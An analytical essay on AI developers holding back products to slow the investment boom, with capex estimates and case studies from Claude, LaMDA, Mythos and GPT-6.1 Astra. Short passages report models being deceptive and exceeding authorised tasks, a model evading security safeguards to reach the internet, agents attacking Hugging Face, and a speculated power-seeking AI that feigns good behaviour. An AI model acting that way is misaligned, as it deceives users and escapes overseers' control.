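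Companies may also be investing because of what they expect AI to do later, whatever their current products earn. Wachter and Wachter try to infer these expectations from how much companies are spending. They assume that companies invest only if they expect at least to break even, and ask how much more productive AI would have to become to justify that spending.

The calculation starts with the five companies' capital expenditure in 2022, which was $155 billion. If a quarter of their equipment wears out each year and they were just replacing it, they owned about $620 billion of it. Now suppose AI becomes M times as productive, so that they want M times as much equipment. In the first year they have to go from the 75% that hasn't worn out to the new level. In each of the next three years they replace a quarter of the new, larger stock. In billions of dollars, the total is

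620 × (M − 0.75) + 3 × 0.25 × 620 × M = 620 × (1.75M − 0.75)

The paper puts their combined spending from 2024 to 2027 at $2,452 billion, which gives M ≈ 2.7. Companies are therefore spending as if AI had become about 2.7 times as productive. The required return cancels out of the calculation as long as it stays constant.

Much of that money has not been spent yet. The $1,090 billion for 2027 is the paper's own estimate, since none of the five companies has given formal guidance for that year. If 2027 spending only matched the $755 billion forecast for 2026, M would still be very large, at about 2.4.

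A bubble would produce the same numbers, because the calculation relies on managers' expectations even when they are too optimistic. A company that expects to take its rivals' customers may also build more than the industry as a whole can use. Wachter and Wachter check this second problem by treating each company as if it expected to be the only survivor. Even then, the implied multiple ranges from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle, so rivalry alone doesn't explain the companies' bet. The estimate would be too low if companies hold back capacity to keep prices high or if their managers are cautious.

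This is evidence that expectations of future AI drive much of the boom, but it doesn't show where those expectations came from. If a manager tried ChatGPT in December 2022, concluded that AI would transform the economy, and invested for that reason, the investment was due to both expectations and ChatGPT. Products and expectations therefore overlap as explanations, so it would be a mistake to subtract the effect of one from the other.

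### Why the later boom does not settle it

Given how much companies have spent since, it's tempting to conclude that Habryka was right, or that he was far too cautious. The five companies' capital expenditure, as Wachter and Wachter report it, went like this:

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital expenditure | $155 billion | $150 billion | $226 billion | $381 billion | $755 billion |
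| Change from the year before | | −3% | +51% | +69% | +98% |

By 2025 the companies were spending $231 billion a year more than in 2023, over twenty times Habryka's $10 billion. But Christiano also expected people to recognize AI's importance, and he thought that without ChatGPT they would have done so a few months later. A boom that started in 2024, when GPT-4 had been available for most of a year, fits that view just as well.

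The small drop in spending in 2023 isn't much evidence against Habryka either. Amazon cut its spending by $11 billion, which outweighed small increases at Microsoft and Alphabet, and companies can move money to AI without changing the total. Data centres also take time to plan and build, so a decision made in early 2023 might not affect spending until 2024.

Christiano thought it would be better to ask how much spending a release had brought forward, and by how long. Suppose that discovering what language models could do was always going to raise spending by $30 billion a year, and that ChatGPT made this happen four months early. Its counterfactual effect would then be a one-time increase of $10 billion, though someone looking at the spending afterwards might credit ChatGPT with the full $30 billion a year. A release still has an effect even if something else would have triggered the same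 spending later. When a commenter argued that RLHF had made no difference if others would have developed it anyway, Christiano replied that doing things sooner is the main effect of most work in science and engineering.

Company budgets would be much better evidence than the totals. Google and Microsoft must have had plans for chips and data centres before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022, and they presumably revised them afterwards. If they made large increases before GPT-4 came out in March, ChatGPT probably caused them, although the companies might have made the same increases a few months later without it. If most of the increases came after GPT-4, Christiano's account is more plausible. It would be hardest to find out whether Google would have reacted as strongly to GPT-4 if it hadn't already declared a code red. Pichai's remark that Google would have launched its own chatbot a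 few months later anyway supports Christiano, but he made it more than two years afterwards and had reason to play down how much OpenAI had rushed him.

Founders and early investors of AI companies started in 2023 could say whether they planned to enter the field before ChatGPT's release, though their emails from that winter would be better evidence than their memories. If many had no such plans, and their companies are still important, the release would have had a larger and more lasting effect than Christiano's estimate allows.

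Forecasts could help too, because people recorded them at the time. Wachter and Wachter note that the typical forecast for AGI on Metaculus, a forecasting site, moved from about 2060 to about 2028 in the four years to March 2026. If most of that change came in December 2022, ChatGPT probably caused more of it than if it came after GPT-4 or gradually over several years. Surveys of AI researchers are less useful because both ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the 2022 survey and the next one. Between those surveys, the date by which researchers thought machines had an even chance of outperforming people at every task moved 13 years closer.

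## The case for holding products back, and the objections to it

A developer can decide whether to sell a product, when, and to whom, though it can't control how investors and rivals react if the product succeeds. Christiano guessed that the release of ChatGPT brought AGI forward by one to four weeks. Even an effect that small could justify holding a product back, if people would use the extra weeks well and the developer lost little by waiting.

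### Forms of restraint

Suppose a developer has finished a model that can do most of a bookkeeper's work. The developer could keep the model unreleased, or delay its release by some months. It could sell the model only to a few chosen customers, or sell it to anyone but forbid certain uses. It could also sell the model normally but avoid publicity, such as launch events and impressive demonstrations.

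| Form of restraint | What it weakens | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| No release | Sales, and the evidence that would change investors' and rivals' minds | The developer's own research, and money from investors who see the model privately |
| Delay | The same, but only until the developer or a rival launches | Everything after the launch |
| A few chosen customers | What outsiders learn about demand | Much of the revenue, if the customers are large |
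| Excluded uses | Revenue from those uses | Most sales and nearly all of the publicity |
| No publicity | What investors and rivals believe, for a time | Revenue, and the compute it pays for |

A developer that sells mainly to businesses, as Anthropic does, could turn away individual subscribers and keep most of its income. But restricting a product to some companies may itself attract attention. Keeping quiet also works only while outsiders can't see the sales. Anthropic can no longer hide its sales very well, because a company with publicly traded shares has to report its revenue every quarter.

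Developers exclude certain uses of their products mostly to prevent misuse. In *What AI companies can do today to help*, Karnofsky supports some such limits but doubts that they do much to reduce the risks that worry him most. He thinks the hype from seeing what a system can do might be more dangerous than the harm the system does directly. A ban on using the model for AI research would be an exception, since it would directly slow other developers' research.

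Karnofsky also suggests asking whether a company would have made the same decision for purely commercial reasons. A developer that is short of chips has to ration access anyway, and one whose model insults customers will delay the launch to fix it. Such decisions may slow a boom a little, but they are weak evidence that the company will give up profits when it matters.

### What the argument needs

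The argument for holding back a particular product has five premises:

1. The product would earn enough to surprise investors and rivals.
2. Their response would bring dangerous AI closer.
3. If the developer holds the product back, no rival will soon sell something similar.
4. People would use the extra time to make AI safer.
5. The reduction in risk is worth more than what the developer and its customers lose.

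The third premise requires the developer to be ahead, and the size of its lead limits how much time it can gain by acting alone. Suppose a launch would permanently raise AI spending by 5%, and a rival is three months from launching a similar product. If the developer holds back for a year, the rise in spending comes three months late, and the industry misses out on about four and a half days' worth of spending at that year's rate. For the other nine months, the developer loses sales and achieves almost nothing. A developer that is behind achieves almost nothing by holding back at all, because customers can already buy a better product elsewhere.

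On the fourth premise, Karnofsky argued in 2023 that transformative AI was at least 10% likely within ten years, while most safety work was at an early stage. But Lifland thinks getting the risk from AI very low would take many years of slowdown. If so, holding back one product would contribute very little.

### Whether rivals would sell it anyway

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how quickly open-weight models catch up with proprietary ones. For each major open-weight release, Raschka looked for the first day on which a publicly available proprietary model had matched its score on an index of benchmark results. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out in November, and it has grown by a day each day since. The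 best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

About three months seems a reasonable first guess at how long a leading developer could keep a new capability to itself. Epoch AI's own index shows an average gap of four months since January 2026. Other companies with closed models may be closer behind the leader. Amodei, quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), wrote that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

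Public benchmarks may make followers look closer to the leaders than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and finds that open models lag by 4 to 6 months on the public ones, but by 8 to 10 months on those whose questions are private. A likely reason is that developers can tune a model, deliberately or not, to questions they have seen. A customer's own work is more like a private test, so the longer lag is probably the more relevant one for customers.

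Raschka also measures the gap from the date the leader releases its model, and notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Rivals can learn from a released model by training on its outputs, a practice called distillation. They cannot do this with a withheld model, so it might stay ahead for longer than the measured gap suggests.

Open-weight models used to lag further behind the leading models. According to SemiAnalysis' comparison, they did not match GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from ChatGPT's first year, until July 2024. They matched GPT-4o that December, about seven months after its release. If open-weight models had been the only competition, holding back a leading model would have gained much more time in 2023 than in 2026.

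A rival with an equally good model might still not build the same product. Google had a chatbot comparable to ChatGPT in 2022 but had not released it, partly because nobody had shown how many people wanted one. A developer that withholds a new kind of product could therefore hide how popular it would be for longer than the developer could keep its technical lead. But the developer would have to recognise in advance that the product would be a hit, and OpenAI's employees badly underestimated how popular ChatGPT would be. For products that everyone already knows will sell, such as better coding agents, rivals need only a good enough model, and the shorter estimates are more realistic.

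### Whether a delay makes later progress more abrupt

A delay can also create an overhang, which is unused potential that builds up and then comes into use quickly. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano made this argument against slowing AI by refusing to make it more useful. He said people would underestimate AI for longer and react more suddenly once they realised their mistake.

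He would also much prefer the first transformative models to cost $10 billion to train rather than $1 billion, because slower spending now leaves room for faster growth later. A developer that has spent $1 billion on a model can probably raise ten times as much once people see what the model can do. One that has spent $10 billion would need $100 billion for the same tenfold increase, as well as chips and power supplies that take years to build.

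Christiano also expects most of the effective safety work to happen once researchers have systems that are close to dangerous, when they can study real cases of a model deceiving people instead of imagining them. An early delay could therefore do harm by shortening this stage, even if it makes dangerous AI arrive later. Suppose restraint adds 12 weeks to the early years but makes the final stage 6 weeks shorter. Dangerous AI arrives 6 weeks later, but if safety researchers achieve three times as much in a late week as in an early one, they gain 12 early weeks of work and lose the equivalent of 18. Christiano thought effects like these would cancel most of the benefit of slower progress.

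Part of this objection was stronger in 2023 than it is now. The largest technology companies already spend so much that they couldn't quickly increase their spending tenfold. If disappointed investors spent less for a year and then changed their minds, factories and power companies would limit how fast the industry could catch up.

The argument that later weeks matter more for reducing AI risk has also become more favourable to restraint. Christiano wrote that people were doing little per week to reduce AI risk in 2018, so speeding up AI development by a week then did little harm. In his July 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Karnofsky said that earlier slowdowns had postponed the risk, but that people did little with the extra time. He thought a slowdown would be more valuable in 2025, when researchers had many concrete projects and better models to study. If so, time gained in 2026 should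 be more valuable still.

Alexander (2026) argues in *Against SURA* that if the race can't be stopped, careful developers should build up a lead and use it all at the last moment, when very advanced AI systems can help with alignment research. Whether the lead is two months or six, they can spend it "more or less wisely". This plan favours selling products now if the revenue helps to build the lead. But CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, expects Anthropic to have less than a month of lead to use, which would leave little reason to save it for later.

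Karnofsky's 2023 essay mentions a hardware version of the same worry, which is that the later someone builds a powerful AI system, the more computers there will be to run copies of it. Holding back a product does little to stop ordinary improvements in computing, but it should reduce orders for AI chips, so the problem is more serious when developers delay research than when they delay sales.

### Whether it is too late, and what the public learns

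By early 2023 some people thought AI had already attracted so much attention that restraint was pointless. Karnofsky disagreed, arguing that people forget news quickly and that investment had "tons of room to go up". He was right about investment. The largest technology companies have since increased their capital expenditure about fivefold.

That reply is less convincing now. Spending can still rise, but the largest companies have little free cash flow left, so they would increasingly have to borrow. Most large investors already believe that AI can make money, so holding a product back now matters mainly if it would open a market few people expect.

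Some people welcomed hype as a warning to society about what was coming. Karnofsky worried that people would easily grasp that AI is powerful and conclude that people like themselves should build it first, while the less obvious risks would remain hard to take seriously. He thought that when a model misbehaved in public, its developer might apply a superficial fix and everyone would relax. He also doubted that society could adapt to problems as they appeared, because he expected change to become extremely fast.

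Both sides can find support in what happened next. Alexander writes that people working on AI safety saw little chance of a global pause until about 2023, and became more hopeful as ChatGPT made the public aware of AI. Christiano, too, thought bringing forward a "ChatGPT-style wakeup" was plausibly good. But the reaction Karnofsky feared is common. Amodei's worry about authoritarian states is one example, although in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he also wants the field to slow down.

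A developer could inform the public without a full commercial launch, either by demonstrating a model or by just publishing a report on its dangers. Neither would be as persuasive as letting millions of people try the model. But trying the model persuades investors as well as voters and politicians, and a developer can't easily reach one group without the other.

### Revenue, influence and safety work

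A careful developer that sells too little may fall behind and lose its influence over the rest of the field. As an alternative, Amodei describes a "race to the top", in which other companies adopt a careful company's published safety techniques and copy its practices to compete for staff. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. He writes that once a few recruits have done so, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice.

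Amodei has an obvious interest in believing this, and he doesn't name the practices or say how many cases there are. But CA23, who calls Anthropic's strategy "deeply flawed", thinks the company has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices, and that commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy.

Karnofsky describes a more technical kind of influence in the 2025 interview. A frontier developer can put a lot of work into making a safety measure cheap enough for its competitors to adopt. His example is Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which make it harder to trick a model into giving forbidden help. Some good researchers also join a company because they want to do this work, so better recruitment may make up for part of what the company loses by being cautious.

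Amodei admits that being ahead makes the race to the top work better but also speeds up the field. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post illustrates the trade-off with numbers. Suppose the transition to advanced AI has an 80% chance of going well if a careful developer leads it, and a 60% chance if anyone else does. If the careful developer has a one in four chance of leading, its participation raises the overall chance from 60% to 65%. But if its success also makes everyone hurry, lowering the chance of a good outcome by more than five percentage points whoever leads, the world would be better off without that developer.

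That calculation concerns leaving the race, whereas commercial restraint may mean giving up only one of many products. The cost can still be large, because a developer with lower revenue also tends to raise less from investors. Some of the lost money would have paid for safety work, but most would have gone toward more capable models. For somebody who wants AI to develop more slowly, the smaller research budget is partly a benefit. It becomes a problem if less careful companies take the customers and spend the money on the same research.

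### Learning from wide use, and what users lose

Wide use can reveal faults that a developer's own tests miss. Suppose a serious fault appears once in a million conversations. Testers who hold 10,000 conversations have about a 1% chance of seeing it. Over 3 million conversations, the chance rises to 95%. Over 300 million, the fault should appear about 300 times, often enough for researchers to work out the cause.

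These numbers are a good argument against keeping a model entirely secret, but a weaker one for selling it to everyone at once, because a limited release could produce a few million conversations. The developer must also notice the fault when it happens. Karnofsky mentions Clio, an Anthropic system for studying trends in how people use its models while protecting customers' privacy.

Some faults may not appear however many people use the model. Karnofsky thinks an AI system that wanted power might do best by being helpful and honest until people had put it in charge of almost everything. Years of good behaviour would then be weak evidence of safety. Developers can also use what they learn from customers to improve a model's abilities, so a wide release could speed up research as well as help with safety. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed laboratories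 could pull ahead of open-weight ones by training directly on users' feedback.

Holding a product back also deprives people of its benefits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Most AI products don't cure diseases, and customers who had to wait three months for a better coding agent would lose some time and money. But Zhang and colleagues' estimates suggest that customers gain more from better models than rivals lose, so restraint hurts customers as well as reducing the developer's profits.

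Karnofsky argued in 2025 that humanity can count on the benefits of AI if it avoids the dangers, so a substantial delay would be worthwhile. But the benefits would come too late for people who die during the delay. If a product would end a disease that kills 100,000 people a year, withholding it for three months would lead to about 25,000 deaths. To save as many lives on average, the delay would have to reduce the chance of a catastrophe that kills all eight billion people by about three in a million. Even a reduction that small is uncertain, because the delay may slow AI progress by only a few days, and nobody knows how much that would lower the risk. A developer could avoid most of this tradeoff by releasing a model for medical research while withholding it from other uses.

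### Models that developers keep for themselves

A developer can hold a model back from customers while its own researchers use it every day. According to a summary by Fudan University of an Anthropic document, Claude had written over 80% of the code merged into the company's internal repositories by May 2026. Before Claude Code came out in early 2025, the figure was below 10%. Anthropic's engineers were also merging about eight times as much code per quarter as in 2024. More code doesn't mean proportionately more progress, but these changes probably sped up research at least somewhat.

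Withholding such a model from customers may keep investors from learning about demand, but it doesn't slow the developer's own research. To slow that research, the developer would need a rule about internal use, such as the waiting period Amodei proposed.

Selling products and training stronger models are separate decisions, so a developer has four broad options:

| | Keeps training stronger models | Stops training them |
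|---|---|---|
| Sells widely | Ordinary competition | Revenue continues while capability research stops |
| Holds products back | Research continues out of public view | The developer leaves the race |

*Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) defends a plan close to the top right of this table. A frontier developer would stop capability research and move the staff to alignment and products, then resume training if other companies didn't follow. This is nearly the reverse of commercial restraint. The developer would keep earning money and attracting investors, and its success might still encourage rivals. But it would stop advancing the frontier, and it could wait longer because customers would still be paying.

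Another disadvantage of the bottom left of the table is that outsiders can't see how far AI has advanced. Governments and independent researchers would judge AI by older models, and might have little warning before a much stronger one appeared. A developer could reduce this problem by giving independent evaluators access to its unreleased models, as Amodei recommends. Without a measure like this, a developer that keeps its best models to itself could look cautious while moving as fast as before.

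### Karnofsky's later view

In the 2025 interview, Karnofsky, who by then worked at Anthropic, emphatically rejected the idea that the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, all the developers would prefer a shared slowdown, but each does better by racing. Suppose two developers each rate racing while the other slows down at 4, a shared slowdown at 3, a shared race at 2, and slowing down alone at 1. Each gains by racing whatever the other does, so they both race and end up with 2 when they could have had 3. An enforceable agreement to slow down would help them both.

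Karnofsky thinks many developers don't have these preferences, because they don't believe in the risks or would accept them for a chance of winning. In the example, such a developer might rate the shared race at 3 and the shared slowdown at 2, and would have no reason to sign an agreement. He said Anthropic's rivals would be delighted if it withdrew, because they would have a better chance of winning and could recruit more easily. He expected AI progress to slow only slightly even if everyone who shared his concerns left the field. He would welcome the slower progress in itself but thought the overall result would be bad.

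This differs from the picture Karnofsky gave in late 2022, of two companies that hurry only because each fears the other. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested that the older picture might have been accurate around 2019 to 2021, when a few laboratories with worried leaders dominated the field. Karnofsky agreed that withdrawing would have had a larger effect then, but still thought the effect would have been moderate. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* described pressure not to slow down alone, but they may not share their executives' preferences.

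Karnofsky was talking mainly about leaving the race, so he didn't withdraw his advice about hype. His new position removes one reason for that advice, the hope that rivals would respond to one company's restraint by slowing down. Another reason still applies, because even a company that badly wants to race has to raise money, and it can raise more after another company has shown that customers will pay.

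He also considered what he would do if he ran an AI company that had a possibly dangerous system but no clear evidence that it was malign. He said he might pause if he thought this would push governments and other companies to act, rather than laugh at it and carry on. This test is more demanding than his 2023 advice, which favoured fewer flashy demonstrations by default.

Karnofsky's wife co-founded Anthropic and is its president, and he said in the interview that he was "not exactly a neutral party". His later view is convenient for someone in that position. But she already had a stake in the company when he recommended restraint in 2023, so that stake can't fully explain why he changed his mind.

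## What happened when developers held products back

Developers have kept finished models off the market several times since 2021, usually because they thought the models were unsafe or not good enough. Anthropic's decision to hold back its first chatbot is the only well-known case in which the developer said it wanted to avoid starting a race.

### An early Claude

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of selling it, according to the company's *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023). Amodei later said on Nikhil Kamath's podcast, as NDTV reports, that Anthropic worried a release would "kick off an arms race" and leave too little time to build such systems safely. After OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, he decided the race had started anyway, and Anthropic launched Claude in March 2023.

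Amodei gave this account years later, and it makes his company look good. But it fits reasonably well with what Anthropic wrote in March 2023, that it had started to deploy Claude once its lead over publicly available models had narrowed. The company seems to have wanted to avoid being visibly ahead, which was no longer a concern after ChatGPT came out.

Amodei calls the decision "very commercially expensive" and thinks it probably cost Anthropic the lead in consumer AI. This is hard to check because ChatGPT's success surprised its developers, and an early Claude might have attracted as little attention as GPT-3 did. A small company without Microsoft's data centres might also have struggled to serve tens of millions of visitors. Anthropic could still raise money from investors who knew what it had developed. The Financial Times reported in February 2023, before Claude was on sale, that Google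 had invested about $300 million in the company.

Amodei thinks "probably the world gained a few months" when Anthropic held Claude back. He must mean months before the race began, which are worth much less than months before advanced AI arrives. Christiano guessed that ChatGPT made people notice language models a few months early and so brought AGI forward by one to four weeks. Claude might have had a similar effect if it had been released in the summer of 2022 and done as well. If it had a one in four chance of doing that well, holding it back delayed AGI by an expected two days to a week.

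It also isn't clear how anyone could have used the extra time. In his September 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that slowing AI down made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to teach researchers much about aligning dangerous ones. He compared such research to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Delaying the start of the boom mostly adds time when models are at their weakest. If he was right about 2023, the months Anthropic gained in 2022 did little for safety.

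### Whether word of Claude reached OpenAI

Some people suspect that OpenAI developed ChatGPT partly because somebody there had seen or heard about a demonstration of Claude. One person who suggested this called it a best guess but gave it a probability of only about 30%, because there were many other possible explanations.

Some later reporting fits a weaker version of the idea. Hao and Warzel (2023) reported in The Atlantic's *Inside the Chaos at OpenAI* that rumours of an Anthropic chatbot were spreading inside OpenAI before its leaders told employees in November 2022 to launch one within weeks. The rumours could have hurried the launch even if nobody at OpenAI had seen Claude. But OpenAI had been working on a chatbot since early 2022, and the success of image generators gave it another reason to release one.

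One defender of Anthropic ranked the options by how much they speed up AI, from least to most: building nothing, building a model in complete secrecy, building one that competitors find out about, demonstrating it, and selling it with heavy publicity. If the conjecture is right, Anthropic aimed for complete secrecy and didn't quite manage it, because the public and most investors learned nothing but a rival that could build the same thing learned enough to hurry. OpenAI still made its own decision to launch, and without that launch Google would have had no rush of users to react to.

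### What Anthropic had promised

Some of Anthropic's early supporters believed it had promised not to push the frontier of AI capabilities. An employee reportedly said the company planned to stay near the front, so that its safety research would be relevant, but not at the very front, where it would make the race worse. Amodei reportedly told an early investor and others something similar.

Anthropic gave investors a different impression in a 2023 pitch document that TechCrunch obtained, predicting that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". In March 2024 it released Claude 3, which beat OpenAI's GPT-4 on many benchmarks, and critics accused Anthropic of breaking its word.

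Defenders argue that the two messages are compatible. A company could train the strongest model, keep it in reserve, and release improvements only when a competitor caught up. New entrants would know that it could always outdo them and might not bother to compete. Alternatively, Anthropic could have meant to stay ahead of newcomers but level with OpenAI. Critics doubt that investors would put billions of dollars into a company that had promised never to sell a product clearly better than its main rival's.

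The dispute rests largely on people's memories of private conversations, so it may never be settled. If there was a promise, it no longer held by June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which topped every major benchmark, according to The Next Web.

### Google's chatbots before ChatGPT

Google held its chatbots back for longer than Anthropic did, and for more ordinary reasons. Its researchers built Meena in 2020 and developed it into LaMDA, which the company announced in May 2021. Kruppa and Schechner (2023), in The Wall Street Journal's *How Google Became Cautious of AI and Gave Microsoft an Opening*, report that executives rebuffed the researchers who wanted to release it, saying at least once that it did not meet Google's standards for safety and fairness. From August 2022, selected users could try a restricted version in a test app.

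Google had reasons to hold back a chatbot that were unrelated to slowing a race. Two weeks after ChatGPT came out, employees asked whether Google had missed an opportunity. Jeff Dean, who led its AI research, replied that the company faced much more "reputational risk" than a startup if its chatbot gave people wrong information, CNBC reported at the time. A chatbot could also have hurt Google's advertising business.

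Google's caution is still fairly good evidence that holding a product back can hide how much people want it. For 18 months, one of the world's richest technology companies had a capable chatbot, LaMDA, and talked about it in public, but no investment boom followed. LaMDA even became world news in June 2022, when the Google engineer Blake Lemoine said it was sentient, but investors didn't respond as they did a few months later, when ChatGPT drew millions of users. It's possible, though, that LaMDA would have been less appealing than ChatGPT, and that investors would have learned little even if Google had released it.

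Google lost some of its best researchers by holding the chatbot back. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, who had led the work on it, left in 2021 and founded a rival company, Character.AI. In 2024 Google paid about $2.7 billion to license Character.AI's technology and bring Shazeer back, according to The Wall Street Journal. Holding a product back can therefore create new competitors, if employees who are impatient to see people use their work leave to start their own companies.

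Google quickly gave up its caution once ChatGPT succeeded. It announced Bard, which ran on a version of LaMDA, less than ten weeks after OpenAI launched ChatGPT.

### A promise to pause, withdrawn

By 2026 Anthropic had made a more formal promise about training in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out the safeguards the company needed before it could go on to more dangerous models. PC Gamer quotes the original commitment, which required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with its own safety procedures. In February 2026 the company replaced this policy with a version that drops the commitment to pause. Anthropic now commits to putting safeguards in place and publishing safety evaluations and regular reports on how it handles the risks.

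Anthropic reasoned, roughly, that stopping alone is pointless while competitors carry on. It repeated the argument in June, saying that a pause by one laboratory would only change who leads the field (Quartz, 2026). A credible slowdown would need several well-funded laboratories in different countries to stop under the same conditions and to be able to check on one another.

Someone who worked on policies of this kind later wrote that a substantial voluntary pause had never been a core goal. The hope was that companies' own rules would become a minimum standard for regulation. Critics replied that earlier descriptions of these policies had said companies would delay development if necessary, and had made no exception for cases where rivals continued.

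The old commitment covered training rather than sales, so dropping it did not put any product on the market. But it had required Anthropic to slow down under certain conditions, whatever its competitors did. Without it, the company must decide on each pause separately, while it can see what its rivals are selling.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, two months after changing its policy, Anthropic kept a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, off general sale, citing its skill at hacking. The company gave the model only to selected organisations, so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their own software before attackers had similar tools. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that the model was about seven months ahead of the previous trend at exploiting software flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear.

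Anthropic restricted models of this class to selected customers for about two months. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, which The Next Web describes as a version of Mythos with guardrails that block high-risk requests in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Blocking these uses instead of selecting customers allowed Anthropic to sell to nearly everyone.

Investors showed no sign of losing interest in the meantime. Anthropic raised $65 billion in May, and its second-quarter revenue was about two and a half times its first-quarter revenue. Coding agents probably explain most of that growth, and they would have sold well anyway. But publicly calling a model too dangerous to sell is also striking publicity for the company that built it. If Karnofsky was right that fewer flashy demonstrations are better, restricting a model's release while publicizing it worldwide is a poor way to slow an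 investment boom.

Fortune (2026) reports that by July American officials had found capabilities in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 similar to those that had worried them in Anthropic's models. The government made OpenAI delay the full release and split it into restricted tiers.

Officials had treated Anthropic more harshly. On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, export controls forced the company to suspend Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5. The suspension lasted twenty days, according to Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*. Anthropic had no choice, so this wasn't restraint, but it gives some idea of what a developer loses when its best models are unavailable.

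Anthropic seems to have lost surprisingly little revenue by withholding its strongest model. Its revenue was $11.6 billion in the second quarter, or about $46 billion a year, and its annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. It could still sell its older models, and most customers presumably used those or waited. So a developer may be able to withhold its strongest model for a few weeks without losing much revenue. For the same reason, withholding it may do little to change investors' beliefs about demand.

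### The September essay and the next Claude

On 12 September 2026 Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. He said AI had been improving much faster since roughly that summer because it was helping to build its own successors. He was also alarmed that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He thought that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet, perhaps causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

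The essay did not commit Anthropic to withholding any product. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". The only step Anthropic took alone was to promise outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Parekh writes that by that evening the heads of OpenAI, SpaceX and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed with Amodei, though Nvidia's Jensen Huang had spoken against slowing down two days earlier.

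Six days after the essay, Reuters reported, citing three unnamed sources, that Anthropic was thinking about launching a new model to counter OpenAI (Wang, Hu and Vinn, 2026, *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say*). OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and some investors were having second thoughts about Anthropic just before its share offering. Astra already accounted for about 13% of the business spending on AI tracked by the expenses company Ramp, compared with about 8% for Claude Fable. Users of the marketplace OpenRouter had spent more on OpenAI's models than on Anthropic's for the first time in over two and a half years.

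Some retellings claimed more than Reuters reported. 潘 (2026), in *从“减速”到“加油”！*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, describes Anthropic as considering an early launch that would disrupt its schedule. Wang and colleagues don't report any change of date. They write that the company was weighing a launch while still evaluating the model's safety and discussing how to balance spending on new models against profitability. Anthropic declined to comment.

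Anthropic did release another generation, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, whose safety documentation Mowshowitz reviewed in November. Nobody outside the company can tell whether competition sped up the release. Amodei had asked for a slowdown coordinated by companies and governments, so launching a new model didn't strictly break his word. But if Reuters' sources are right, a rival's successful product put pressure on Anthropic to respond in the same month that its chief executive was asking everyone to slow down. Anthropic had already been competing hard before the essay. On 1 September, according to 潘, it released Fable 5.1 and charged 75% less for having the model reread text it had already processed.

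On the day of Amodei's essay, Altman confirmed that OpenAI would not go public in 2026, saying that concerns about AI safety made it a bad time. That decision matters to the investment boom because a share offering brings in new capital directly, as Anthropic's did two months later. OpenAI can still raise money privately, though, and Altman did not say that he wanted to reduce investment in AI.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

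Later that month OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, who leads OpenAI's safety work, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks people had authorised.

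Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that OpenAI paused the training of its most powerful models at about the same time, after one of them got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. The pause ended on 1 October, and OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

Shelving GPT-6.1 probably hurt OpenAI less than it would have hurt a company in a weaker position. GPT-6 Astra was only a few weeks old and was winning customers from Anthropic, so OpenAI had a strong product to sell while it worked on the next one. A model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is also a bad product. Karnofsky suggested asking whether a company would have made the same decision for purely commercial reasons, and OpenAI may well have. The decision could still have prevented harm, and it is encouraging that alignment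 tests were able to stop a launch.

There's little sign that the delay made other developers slow down. Anthropic also presented new models in November. Investors had no reason to lower their estimates of demand for AI, because the fault was in one model and its replacement arrived within about two months of the planned date.

### The November pauses

Anthropic took its most extensive steps in the autumn of 2026, and Amodei described them in his second essay on 30 November. The company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect and block dangerous requests. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the pause delayed some launches. Anthropic also postponed pre-training its next generation of models from November to January, to protect them better against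 theft and to improve their alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that it could last longer.

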